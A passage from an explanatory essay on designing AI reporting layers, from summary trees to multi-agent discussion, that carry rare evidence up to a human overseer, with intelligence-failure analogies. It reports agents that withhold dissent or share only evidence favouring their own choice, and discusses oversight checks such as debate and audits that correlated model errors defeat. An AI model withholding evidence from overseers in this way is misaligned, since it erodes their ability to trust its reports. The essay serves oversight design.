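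The result may also depend on where the text is divided. Cunningham and colleagues cite earlier work in which hierarchical summaries helped with scientific papers but did harm in every other field tested. A speech is a natural unit, but splitting a text after a fixed number of words can separate a claim from its caveat. The debates averaged only about 25 speeches, and the score measured how much of a speech's general content came through, not whether any particular fact did.

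Repeated rewriting is a separate danger. Lee and colleagues cite Amr Mohamed and colleagues (2025), who found that distortions accumulate as models rework a text repeatedly, and Philippe Laban and colleagues (2026), who found that models degrade documents when people let them do the editing. Neither finding concerns a tree of summaries, but a fact in such a tree is also rewritten at each layer.

*ConCise* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to worry about a running summary, which a model rewrites each time new documents arrive. By the data-processing inequality, a rewrite cannot by itself recover information the summary has already lost, so losses of early facts can build up unless the model sees those facts again. Suppose a fact has a 99.9% chance of surviving each rewrite. If a model works through 10,000 documents ten at a time, a fact in the first batch goes through 1,000 rewrites and survives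 37% of the time. In a tree of summaries that combines ten items at a time, the same fact goes through only four rewrites and survives 99.6% of the time. By this calculation a tree is much safer, although its real survival rate will be lower because each layer has to discard so much.

How much a tree loses also depends on whether its models average or select. *H-Mem+* (2026) analyzes a system where each upper layer averages the items below it. If one item in ten changes, the average moves by at most a tenth as much, and the same happens at each further layer. After four layers, one unusual document among 10,000 has almost no effect. A model writing a prose summary could instead pass the unusual item up intact or drop it completely, and *H-Mem+* notes that the averaging result doesn't establish anything about such summaries.

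Layers can also mislead a reader who starts at the top and looks for the original evidence. *Semantic Compression Trees* (2026) describes a test in which a system searched a collection of research papers for the one that answered a question. It picked the right paper 20.2% of the time when it worked down through a tree of summaries, and 34.7% of the time when it searched all the summaries at once. The text was the same both times, so the difference comes from the layering. A one- or two-sentence summary at the top of a paper's branch rarely mentions the detail the question is about, so the search goes down the wrong branch.

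None of these experiments planted a rare, decisive fact in a large file and looked for it after each layer. Without such a test, an overseer can only guess the total loss from results for single summaries. If each layer lost 17% of the facts that later turn out to matter, as in the test with 1,540 questions, about 47% would survive four layers with independent losses. If the later layers kept everything the first one had kept, 83% would survive. Both figures may be too high for a fact that appears only once and looks unimportant, and upper layers usually have less room per document than that test allowed.

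### When each model holds part of the evidence

Even perfect summaries of separate files might not bring the right facts together. Psychologists use "hidden profile" tasks, which Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced in 1985, to study this problem in groups of people. Everyone in the group gets the same set of facts, which point to a wrong answer. Each person also gets private facts, and the group can find the right answer only by pooling them.

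Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built 65 such tasks for language models. In one, four agents must choose where to evacuate people. They all know that West City, across a bridge, has hotels ready with supplies, that East Town, through a tunnel, has shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each agent also knows one fact that the others don't, but nobody tells them that their information differs. The first knows that the river is just below the bridge, the second that a dam upstream is about to release water, the third that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that a fire is blocking the truck. Together, these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, leaving North Hill.

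Across 15 models, groups of agents chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, while single agents with all the facts did so 80.7% of the time. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, used the same tasks with 15 open models, including the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and got much the same result.

| Who took part | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
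| People, three tasks (Li and colleagues) | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1, the same three tasks (Li and colleagues) | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |
| 15 models, 65 tasks (Li and colleagues) | 8–22% | 30.1% | 80.7% |
| 15 open models, 65 tasks (Babu and colleagues) | 8.3% | 28.5% | 73.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 65 tasks (Babu and colleagues) | 7.7% | 43.1% | 95.4% |

These tasks show that a model can be very good at using evidence and still bad at getting it from others. The figures don't measure how often groups of models fail in ordinary work, because Li and colleagues generated most of the tasks automatically and kept only those that GPT-4.1 usually got wrong with partial information and right with all of it.

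Li and colleagues traced most of the failure to agents not sharing what they knew. On 18 of the tasks, GPT-4.1 groups were right only 3.7% of the time. When the researchers made every agent disclose everything at the start, the figure rose to 92.6%. With Gemini-2.5-Flash, it rose from 17.3% to 98.2%. Adding a "secretary" that summarized the discussion after each round helped much less, raising GPT-4.1's accuracy to 24.1% and Gemini's to 71.3%. A secretary can't record a fact that nobody has mentioned, such as Mihdhar's visa, which went unmentioned at the New York meeting of June 2001.

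In other tasks, combining the evidence can be harder than gathering it. In *Silo-Bench*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) divided data for 30 computing problems among 2 to 100 agents. The best of three open models, DeepSeek-V3.1, succeeded 36.9% of the time. On the simplest problems, it scored 88% for partial correctness but 62% for complete success. Liu and colleagues took this gap as a sign that the agents had gathered the information but failed to combine it. Near misses may explain some of the gap, because the partial score gave credit for answers close to the right one.

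Babu and colleagues found a clearer example in a set of travel-planning tasks. Agents that had all the facts but did not discuss them were right 36.6% of the time, compared with 49.8% for groups that started with the facts divided among them and talked. Having everything in one place was not enough, as with the CIA's files on Mukhtar.

### Why agents hold evidence back

In *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including Gemini-3.8-Flash, in August and September 2026. After each round of discussion, they compared the answer an agent gave the group with the one it gave when told that nobody else would see it. They counted an agent's dissent as "withheld" if its earlier private answer differed from the majority's but it gave the group the majority's answer. They don't claim that the private answer is what a model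 really believes.

They also worked out when a correct minority can win. Let *c* be the share of dissenters who withhold their view. Let *a* be the share of those who then adopt the majority's answer privately too, and let *γ* be the net rate at which agents who encounter disagreement move toward the right answer. The correct minority grows if the corrections from open dissent outweigh the losses from conformity:

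(1 − *c*)*γ* > *ca*.

Discussion can therefore correct a mistaken group only if *c* is below *γ* / (*γ* + *a*). With *γ* = 0.6 and *a* = 0.5, the limit is about 55%. If agents are only half as good at correcting themselves, so that *γ* = 0.3, it falls to about 38%.

On most tasks, groups gained less from discussion the further they were above their limit. Agents withheld dissent least when a private fact clearly ruled out an option, and most when it was weak compared with what everyone already knew. The Phoenix memo was similarly weak evidence, so a group of models might well have passed over it too.

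More capable models were not always better at sharing information. Models that reason at length before answering tended to share facts that supported their own choice and leave out facts that pointed to the right one. The older GPT-4o-mini shared more of the decisive evidence, and its groups gained more from discussion, even though it was worse at using that evidence.

In Li and colleagues' experiments, telling one of four agents to dissent raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2% but cut Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%. These results fit Betts's view of devil's advocacy as a mixed blessing.

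### Reports to a single decision maker

Most hidden-profile experiments use groups of equals. *Neuro-Inspired Inhibitory Message Passing for Accurate and Token-Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Siboni, Springer and Rostami, 2026) also tested teams organized more like an intelligence agency. In some, workers reported to a lead, who decided. In others, each lead had four workers and reported to a head. Putting a lead or head in charge didn't help when teams used ordinary messages, which contained the sender's reasoning and answer as well as evidence. Every kind of decider was right 5% of the time or less.

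Siboni and colleagues then replaced the messages with the original evidence sentences the senders had mentioned. The system forwarded each sentence only once per round, and only to agents that did not already have it. The deciders' accuracy rose to between 36% and 68%.

Part of the improvement came from removing repetition. In a group of 64 equals, each agent received an average of 3,641 tokens of evidence per round, of which only 85 were new to it. The rest repeated shared facts that pointed to the wrong answer. In a separate test, repeating each shared fact eight times made even a single model less accurate. Such repetition works much like noise in Wohlstetter's sense.

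Shortening the messages was not enough. When a model summarized each round's messages to the length of the forwarded evidence, groups of equals were right only 2–9% of the time. Forwarding a neutral paraphrase of each original sentence worked almost as well as forwarding the original. The summaries did worse because they took the evidence from the senders' own messages, and many senders were arguing for a wrong answer when they mentioned it.

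Adding the senders' reasoning and answers to the forwarded evidence cut accuracy from 88% to 44% with one model and to 54% with another. The Moussaoui case seems to point the other way, because headquarters did harm there by removing the agent's assessment. Henry's conclusion drew on his knowledge of flying, which his readers lacked, whereas Siboni and colleagues' AI agents mostly drew their conclusions from the same misleading facts, so their answers added little except pressure to agree. An assessment is worth passing up when it contains expertise or evidence that the reader doesn't have, but a reader at the top may find it hard to tell whether it does.

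A lead who received most of the evidence could still decide badly. By the final round, the lead had received 81–91% of the private facts, yet teams with a single decider were still 16 to 45 percentage points less accurate than groups of equals that voted. Similarly, George Tenet received the odd details about Moussaoui but did not connect them to the expected attack.

The team experiments used only two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B. Siboni and colleagues tested the newer GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 only in groups of equals, where forwarding the original evidence raised accuracy by 63 and 59 percentage points, respectively. They did not test either model at the head of a hierarchy.

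## Designing AI reporting layers that keep rare evidence

Some of the reasons warnings were lost in 1941 and 2001 hardly apply to AI models, while others apply more strongly. The FBI analyst set the Phoenix memo aside for lack of time, but a model can reread a file cheaply. Lee and colleagues spent $6.69 on ordinary summaries of 300 quarterly reports, or about two cents each. At that price, rereading 10,000 documents with a new question would cost about $220.

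Designers can also give every model in the tree the overseer's question. Washington kept Magic from Hawaii because each new reader put the source at risk, and the wall discouraged FBI analysts from talking to criminal investigators. Models inside one system don't have to face either barrier, although privacy rules may limit which files they can read.

An AI hierarchy is worse off in other ways. Copies of one model may share the same blind spots, and even models from different companies often make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

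Lost information is also harder to notice in an AI hierarchy. In 2002 the FBI could at least count its 68,000 unassigned leads. A model finishes everything on time and produces a fluent summary no matter what it leaves out, so there is no backlog from which people could tell that something was missed.

Other models don't easily notice the gaps either. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave models a text and a copy with some lines removed, and had them list the missing lines. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 99% at spotting lines inserted into poems but only about 73% at spotting deleted ones. Models tended to do worse when fewer lines were missing, which is a bad sign for noticing when rare evidence has been dropped. Fu and colleagues suspect that a gap gives a model's attention mechanism nothing to attend to. These models are now old, but checkers tested in 2026 had similar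 trouble with omissions.

### The overseer's question in every layer

The simplest remedy is to give every layer the AI version of an intelligence requirement. The designer includes the overseer's question in each layer's instructions, along with the actions the overseer could take and roughly what evidence would justify each one.

Models need this guidance because their ratings of importance are unstable without it. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) studied AI tools that write up medical consultations. When two leading models graded the importance of the same details, their agreement was barely above chance, at 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two models with written grading rules scored 0.66. The comparisons used different models and details, so the rules may not explain the whole difference.

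When Lee and colleagues told a model to keep caveats and comparisons, the number of changed decisions fell by about a third, and the cost of the quarterly reports rose only from $6.69 to $8.06.

The greater loss is information that the question doesn't cover. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (2025) includes a prompt that asks for "ONLY information needed to answer the question." A model following that prompt to look for purchases of explosives would correctly drop a memo about flight students. The paper also has a prompt for cases where nobody has asked a question yet, but it covers only "likely questions," and a rare warning usually answers an unlikely one.

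*Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later* (2026) tested summaries focused on a known question and general summaries, both at about a quarter of the original length. The focused summaries did better than random deletion of sentences on the known question, and the general summaries did better than random deletion on questions the summarizer had not seen. Random deletion is a weak baseline, but the results suggest that each reporting layer should answer the current question and also record what else the file contains.

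A shared question also helps less when a document matters only alongside another. *IterCOMP* (2026) notes that existing methods usually compare the question with one document or sentence at a time, which is not enough when the answer is spread across several. For example, anyone who didn't know of Mihdhar's link to a suspected terrorist facility would have had little reason to connect his visa with an attack. Each layer should therefore keep names, dates and account numbers even when they seem irrelevant, so that a later search can connect related reports.

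### Exceptions that nobody merges

Each summary can also include a list of exceptions that higher layers copy word for word. A higher layer could remove an entry only by recording a reason. If the customs memo about fertilizer were in such a tree, the ordinary summary might describe the port's shipments as routine, but the exceptions list would still give the buyer, the quantity and the document number.

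*Structured Distillation for Personalized Agent Memory* (2026) applies a similar rule to records of conversations with an AI agent. The model paraphrases decisions but copies exact values such as error messages and file paths. In the Moussaoui case, a rule like this could have kept the mode control panel detail in the teletype if someone had first listed that detail as an exception.

Minority findings need the same protection. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) describes a case in which three AI agents examined a brain scan. The radiology agent correctly identified enlarged ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain, but the cardiology and internal medicine agents reported that they were normal. The system followed the majority without rechecking the scan. The correct finding stayed in the log, but a doctor who read only the conclusion would not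 have seen it.

Dissent is right often enough to be worth checking. In *Minority Sentinel* (2026), three agents split two to one on 39.1% of test questions, and the lone dissenter was right in 25.5% of those splits. An overseer who checked every split would find the dissenter wrong about three times for each time it was right. That is a much better ratio than in the earlier example of a good filter, where about 99% of flagged reports were noise.

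Deciding automatically when to trust a dissenter is harder. *Minority Sentinel* trained a rule that overturned 48 majorities, 39 of them correctly, but raised overall accuracy by only 1.7 of a possible 10 percentage points. Comparing the evidence seems to work better than looking at voting patterns. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) describes a system that examines the points where agents' reasoning diverges. On two sets of math problems, it found the right answer in 65% and 82% of the cases where only a minority had it. Mathematics is a favorable setting because a checker can often show that a step is wrong, whereas the New York agent who doubted the Phoenix memo had made no error that could be demonstrated this way.

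A rule about dissent doesn't help when everyone agrees on a wrong answer, as happened in another of the medical cases. Exceptions also accumulate. If 10,000 documents were summarized ten at a time and each first-layer summary passed up one exception, the overseer would receive 1,000 exceptions.

### Going back to the originals

Source links let a higher layer check an exception without relying on the layer below. They can also replace the lower layer's paraphrase. *S2G-RAG* (2026) compared two ways of shortening documents for a system that answers questions from several sources. One had a model write summaries, which kept 38% of the words. The other stored pointers to the relevant sentences and gave the system their exact text, which kept 35%. The system answered more questions correctly with the exact text, even though it was slightly shorter.

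A higher layer needs to search the originals directly to find material that no summary mentions. *H-Mem+* describes a system that does this in addition to using a tree of summaries. Removing the direct search lowered the system's score for factual answers from 54.8 to 49.9 out of 100 on a sample of 180 questions about long conversations. Because the sample was small, the true loss could be under one point or more than eight.

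A search is also less reliable when it must find more facts. If it has an independent 0.8 probability of finding each of three necessary facts, it finds all three only 0.8³ ≈ 51% of the time. An overseer investigating a plot with several participants should therefore expect a first search to miss something.

Summaries written to answer one question are a poor guide to another, so the originals should be reread when the question changes. When agents arrested Moussaoui in August 2001, the Phoenix memo had been at FBI headquarters for more than two weeks. A new search of the files for mentions of flight students would have found it. The CIA could likewise have reread its spring reports about Mukhtar when it learned that this was Khalid Sheikh Mohammed's nickname.

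This rereading costs about $220 for 10,000 documents, so a designer can afford to make it automatic. The organization then has to keep the originals and record what it is currently looking for, because otherwise the system can't detect when that changes.

### Different models reading in parallel

How much a second reader helps depends on how often both readers miss the same things. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be their miss rates and *ρ* the correlation between their misses. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the standard formula for the chance that both are wrong:

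*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)].

Suppose each reader misses 20% of signals:

| Correlation between misses | Signals both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% |
| 0.26 | 8.2% |
| 0.36 | 9.8% |
| 1 | 20.0% |

The two middle correlations come from an experiment by Gorbett and colleagues, who tested 15 models on true and false claims. They read each model's judgment from its internal activity instead of its written answer. For two models from the same family, errors correlated at 0.36, and both models accepted 9.8% of the false claims. For models from different families, the figures were 0.26 and 8.9%. When the researchers read the activity another way, mixed-family pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs. A reporting layer therefore still needs accurate readers, even if they come from different companies.

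Large panels provide fewer independent votes than their size suggests, because judges often make the same errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. The formula for the number of independent votes is *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*), where *k* is the number of judges and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 provide about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more judges with the same average correlation could never raise that number above 2.6. When all nine models agreed, their answer still differed from that of the majority of human annotators about 9% of the time, though some of these disagreements were probably due to ambiguous sentences rather than plain mistakes.

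If every model misses an item, the system loses it no matter how it combines their answers. Chen (*When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, 2026) tested 67 models on 330 math problems and found that all the models failed on 5.2% of them. An estimate based on correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3%. Designers therefore can't work out how often a whole group of models will fail together by comparing them two at a time.

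The problem may grow as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same pattern among more accurate models and among models from the same developer.

One more reader is still worth adding where a miss would do serious harm, since even at a correlation of 0.36 it roughly halves the losses in the example. But good instructions probably come first. When Lee and colleagues used two models and chose whichever summary the source supported better, the cost of the quarterly reports rose from $8.06 to $9.07, and the small further drop in changed decisions could easily be due to chance. They also had to stop the checking model from editing the summaries, because its edits tended to remove the context they were trying to keep.

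### A guarantee for important sentences

None of these remedies promises a particular rate of success. Conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses labeled examples to control error rates, can do so under certain conditions. Kuwahara, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees*, apply it to summaries made of sentences copied from the source:

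1. Mark the important sentences in about 100 sample documents.
2. Have a model score every sentence for importance.
3. For each sample document, find the highest cutoff that still keeps the required share of its important sentences.
4. Rank the 100 cutoffs. For an 80% guarantee, take the 20th lowest.
5. In each new document, keep every sentence that scores at or above that cutoff.

This works because a new document from the same source is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. About 80% of the time, its own cutoff will be at least as high as the 20th lowest, and the summary will then keep enough. The guarantee holds even if the model's scores are inaccurate, though poor scores make the summary longer.

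In practice the summaries are long. Kuwahara and colleagues tested the method on earnings calls, in which only about 10% of the sentences were important. They required the method to keep at least 80% of the important sentences in at least 80% of the calls. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best scoring model they tried, it could remove only 37% of the text. A reporting tree that combines ten documents into each summary has to remove about 90% at each layer.

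Telling a model what share of the important material to keep produced much shorter summaries, but only 55–70% of them met the target. Extracting sentences first and then having a model tighten them did considerably better at the same length, though the guarantee no longer applied after the rewrite.

The method has further problems with rare evidence. The guarantee holds on average over documents like the samples, and a decisive document may be unlike any of them. Even if it is similar, it may be among the 20% that the guarantee doesn't cover. A summary also counts as a success if it keeps four of a document's five important sentences, no matter which one it omits. With 100 samples, the strongest possible guarantee is about 99%, and a 99.9% guarantee needs at least 999 samples.

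The guarantee also weakens as layers are added. If four layers each had a 95% guarantee, their combined failure rate could reach 20%. The method therefore seems best suited to the first layer, where documents resemble each other and people can label examples. There it can at least set a minimum standard for routine material.

### A model rewarded for finding omissions

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed AI safety via debate in 2018. Two models argue opposite sides before a human judge, and each gains by exposing the other's mistakes. To check a summary, one model could defend it while the other earned a reward for showing that the summary left out something decisive.

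The details of the challenge matter a good deal. Fox and colleagues created clinical notes with one known fact removed, then asked models to check the notes against the transcripts. The table compares an open question about accuracy and completeness with two methods that first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note.

| Check | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged | Likelihood ratio |
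|---|---|---|---|
| Open question, answered yes or no | 40.3% | 31.8% | 1.3 |
| List and check facts in one step | 36.9% | 6.2% | 6.0 |
| List and check facts in separate steps | 24.6% | 2.7% | 9.1 |

Asking the model whether anything was missing gave almost no useful information. Listing the facts helped because the model could then look for something specific. The separate steps cost about ten times as much per note, but each flag identified the missing fact and how serious its loss was. A designer should therefore require a challenger to quote the omitted passage, link to it so the judge can check it, and explain which of the overseer's options it affects.

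This arrangement avoids some of the trouble with devil's advocates. Officials can ignore general doubts, but they can check a quoted passage against the source. The challenger will always find something to quote, though, because every summary leaves out most of its source. The challenger's reward therefore has to depend on whether the passage would change a decision, so the overseer again has to say what the options are.

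Even the better checks missed most of the planted omissions. They did especially badly when the note repeated the fact elsewhere, for example when a doctor's conclusion relied on an examination result that the examination section no longer mentioned. If 1% of summaries lacked something decisive, only about one in 12 flags from the most selective check would be right, and the rest would be false alarms.

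Gorbett and colleagues list debate as one of the methods that fail if both models make the same mistake. A challenger that rates flight students as irrelevant for the same reasons as the summarizer won't object when the summary leaves them out. The Israeli military's red teams had much the same weakness in September 2023.

### What a random audit can find

Auditors can check for omissions without relying on the models' judgment by reading a random sample of documents and comparing them with the summaries. If they read a share *f* of the documents, and *m* documents contain an omitted fact that matters, the chance of finding at least one of those *m* documents is about 1 − (1 − *f*)^*m*.

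| Documents with an important omission | Read 2% | Read 5% | Read 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 5% | 20% |
| 10 | 18% | 40% | 89% |
| 50 | 64% | 92% | Over 99.9% |
| 150 | 95% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

An audit of 2% of the file is therefore quite good at revealing recurring errors, such as a model regularly dropping caveats. But it is nearly useless for finding the one document that matters, however the random sample is drawn. Auditors would have to read 95% of the file to have a 95% chance of finding a unique item.

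The table's figures hold only if auditors recognize every omission they come across. Fox and colleagues cite a study of AI-drafted messages to patients, in which doctors caught about a quarter to a third of the planted omissions. If auditors notice 30%, reading 2% of the documents gives them a 26% chance of finding at least one of 50 omissions, not 64%.

A clean audit can also miss many omissions. If auditors read 200 of 10,000 documents and find no omissions, the omission rate could still be about 1.5%, or 150 documents.

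Planted facts make better use of auditors' time because the auditors know what to look for. If 59 planted facts all reach the final summary, the auditors can be about 95% confident that the loss rate for such facts is under 5%. But the planted facts have to resemble the evidence they stand in for, including speculative memos as well as explicit threats.

### The overseer's attention

The main objection to nearly all of these remedies is that any rule that sends more material up also sends up more noise, as happened with threat reports after September 11. The overseer has no more time to review it.

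A small tree shows the trade-off. Suppose 1,000 documents each contain one odd item, and only one of those items is decisive. The tree has three layers, with ten entries per summary, and each layer decides independently which odd items to pass on. The overseer has two hours and needs three minutes to check each item, so they can check 40. If more arrive, they pick 40 at random.

| Rule | Each layer passes the decisive item | Each layer passes a harmless item | Items reaching the overseer | Decisive item arrives | Overseer checks it |
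|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 70% | 10% | 1 | 34% | 34% |
| Moderate | 90% | 30% | 28 | 73% | 73% |
| Loose | 96% | 50% | 126 | 88% | 28% |
| Pass everything | 100% | 100% | 1,000 | 100% | 4% |

The moderate rule is the best of the four. The loose rule delivers the decisive item more often, but the overseer is less likely to read that item than under the strict rule. An overseer with seven hours could check all 126 items, so they would do better with the loose rule. The right setting therefore depends on the overseer's time as well as on the models.

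Rereading the original documents can get around part of this limit. Suppose that under the loose rule, another model reads the original behind each of the 126 items and compares it with the overseer's question. If it keeps the decisive item 90% of the time and a harmless one 10% of the time, the overseer gets about 13 items, and the decisive one is among them 80% of the time. That is better than the moderate rule and takes less than half as much of the overseer's time. At a few cents per document, the extra reading would cost a few dollars.

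These figures are invented, and the last step is the most optimistic. A checker that shares the lower layers' blind spots will discard the decisive item too, so adding the checker would gain little. But the checker leaves the overseer time to read about 27 more items, and some of that time should go to randomly chosen items that the models rejected. This would rarely uncover the decisive document, but over many reviews it would show whether the models are rejecting items the overseer would have wanted to see.
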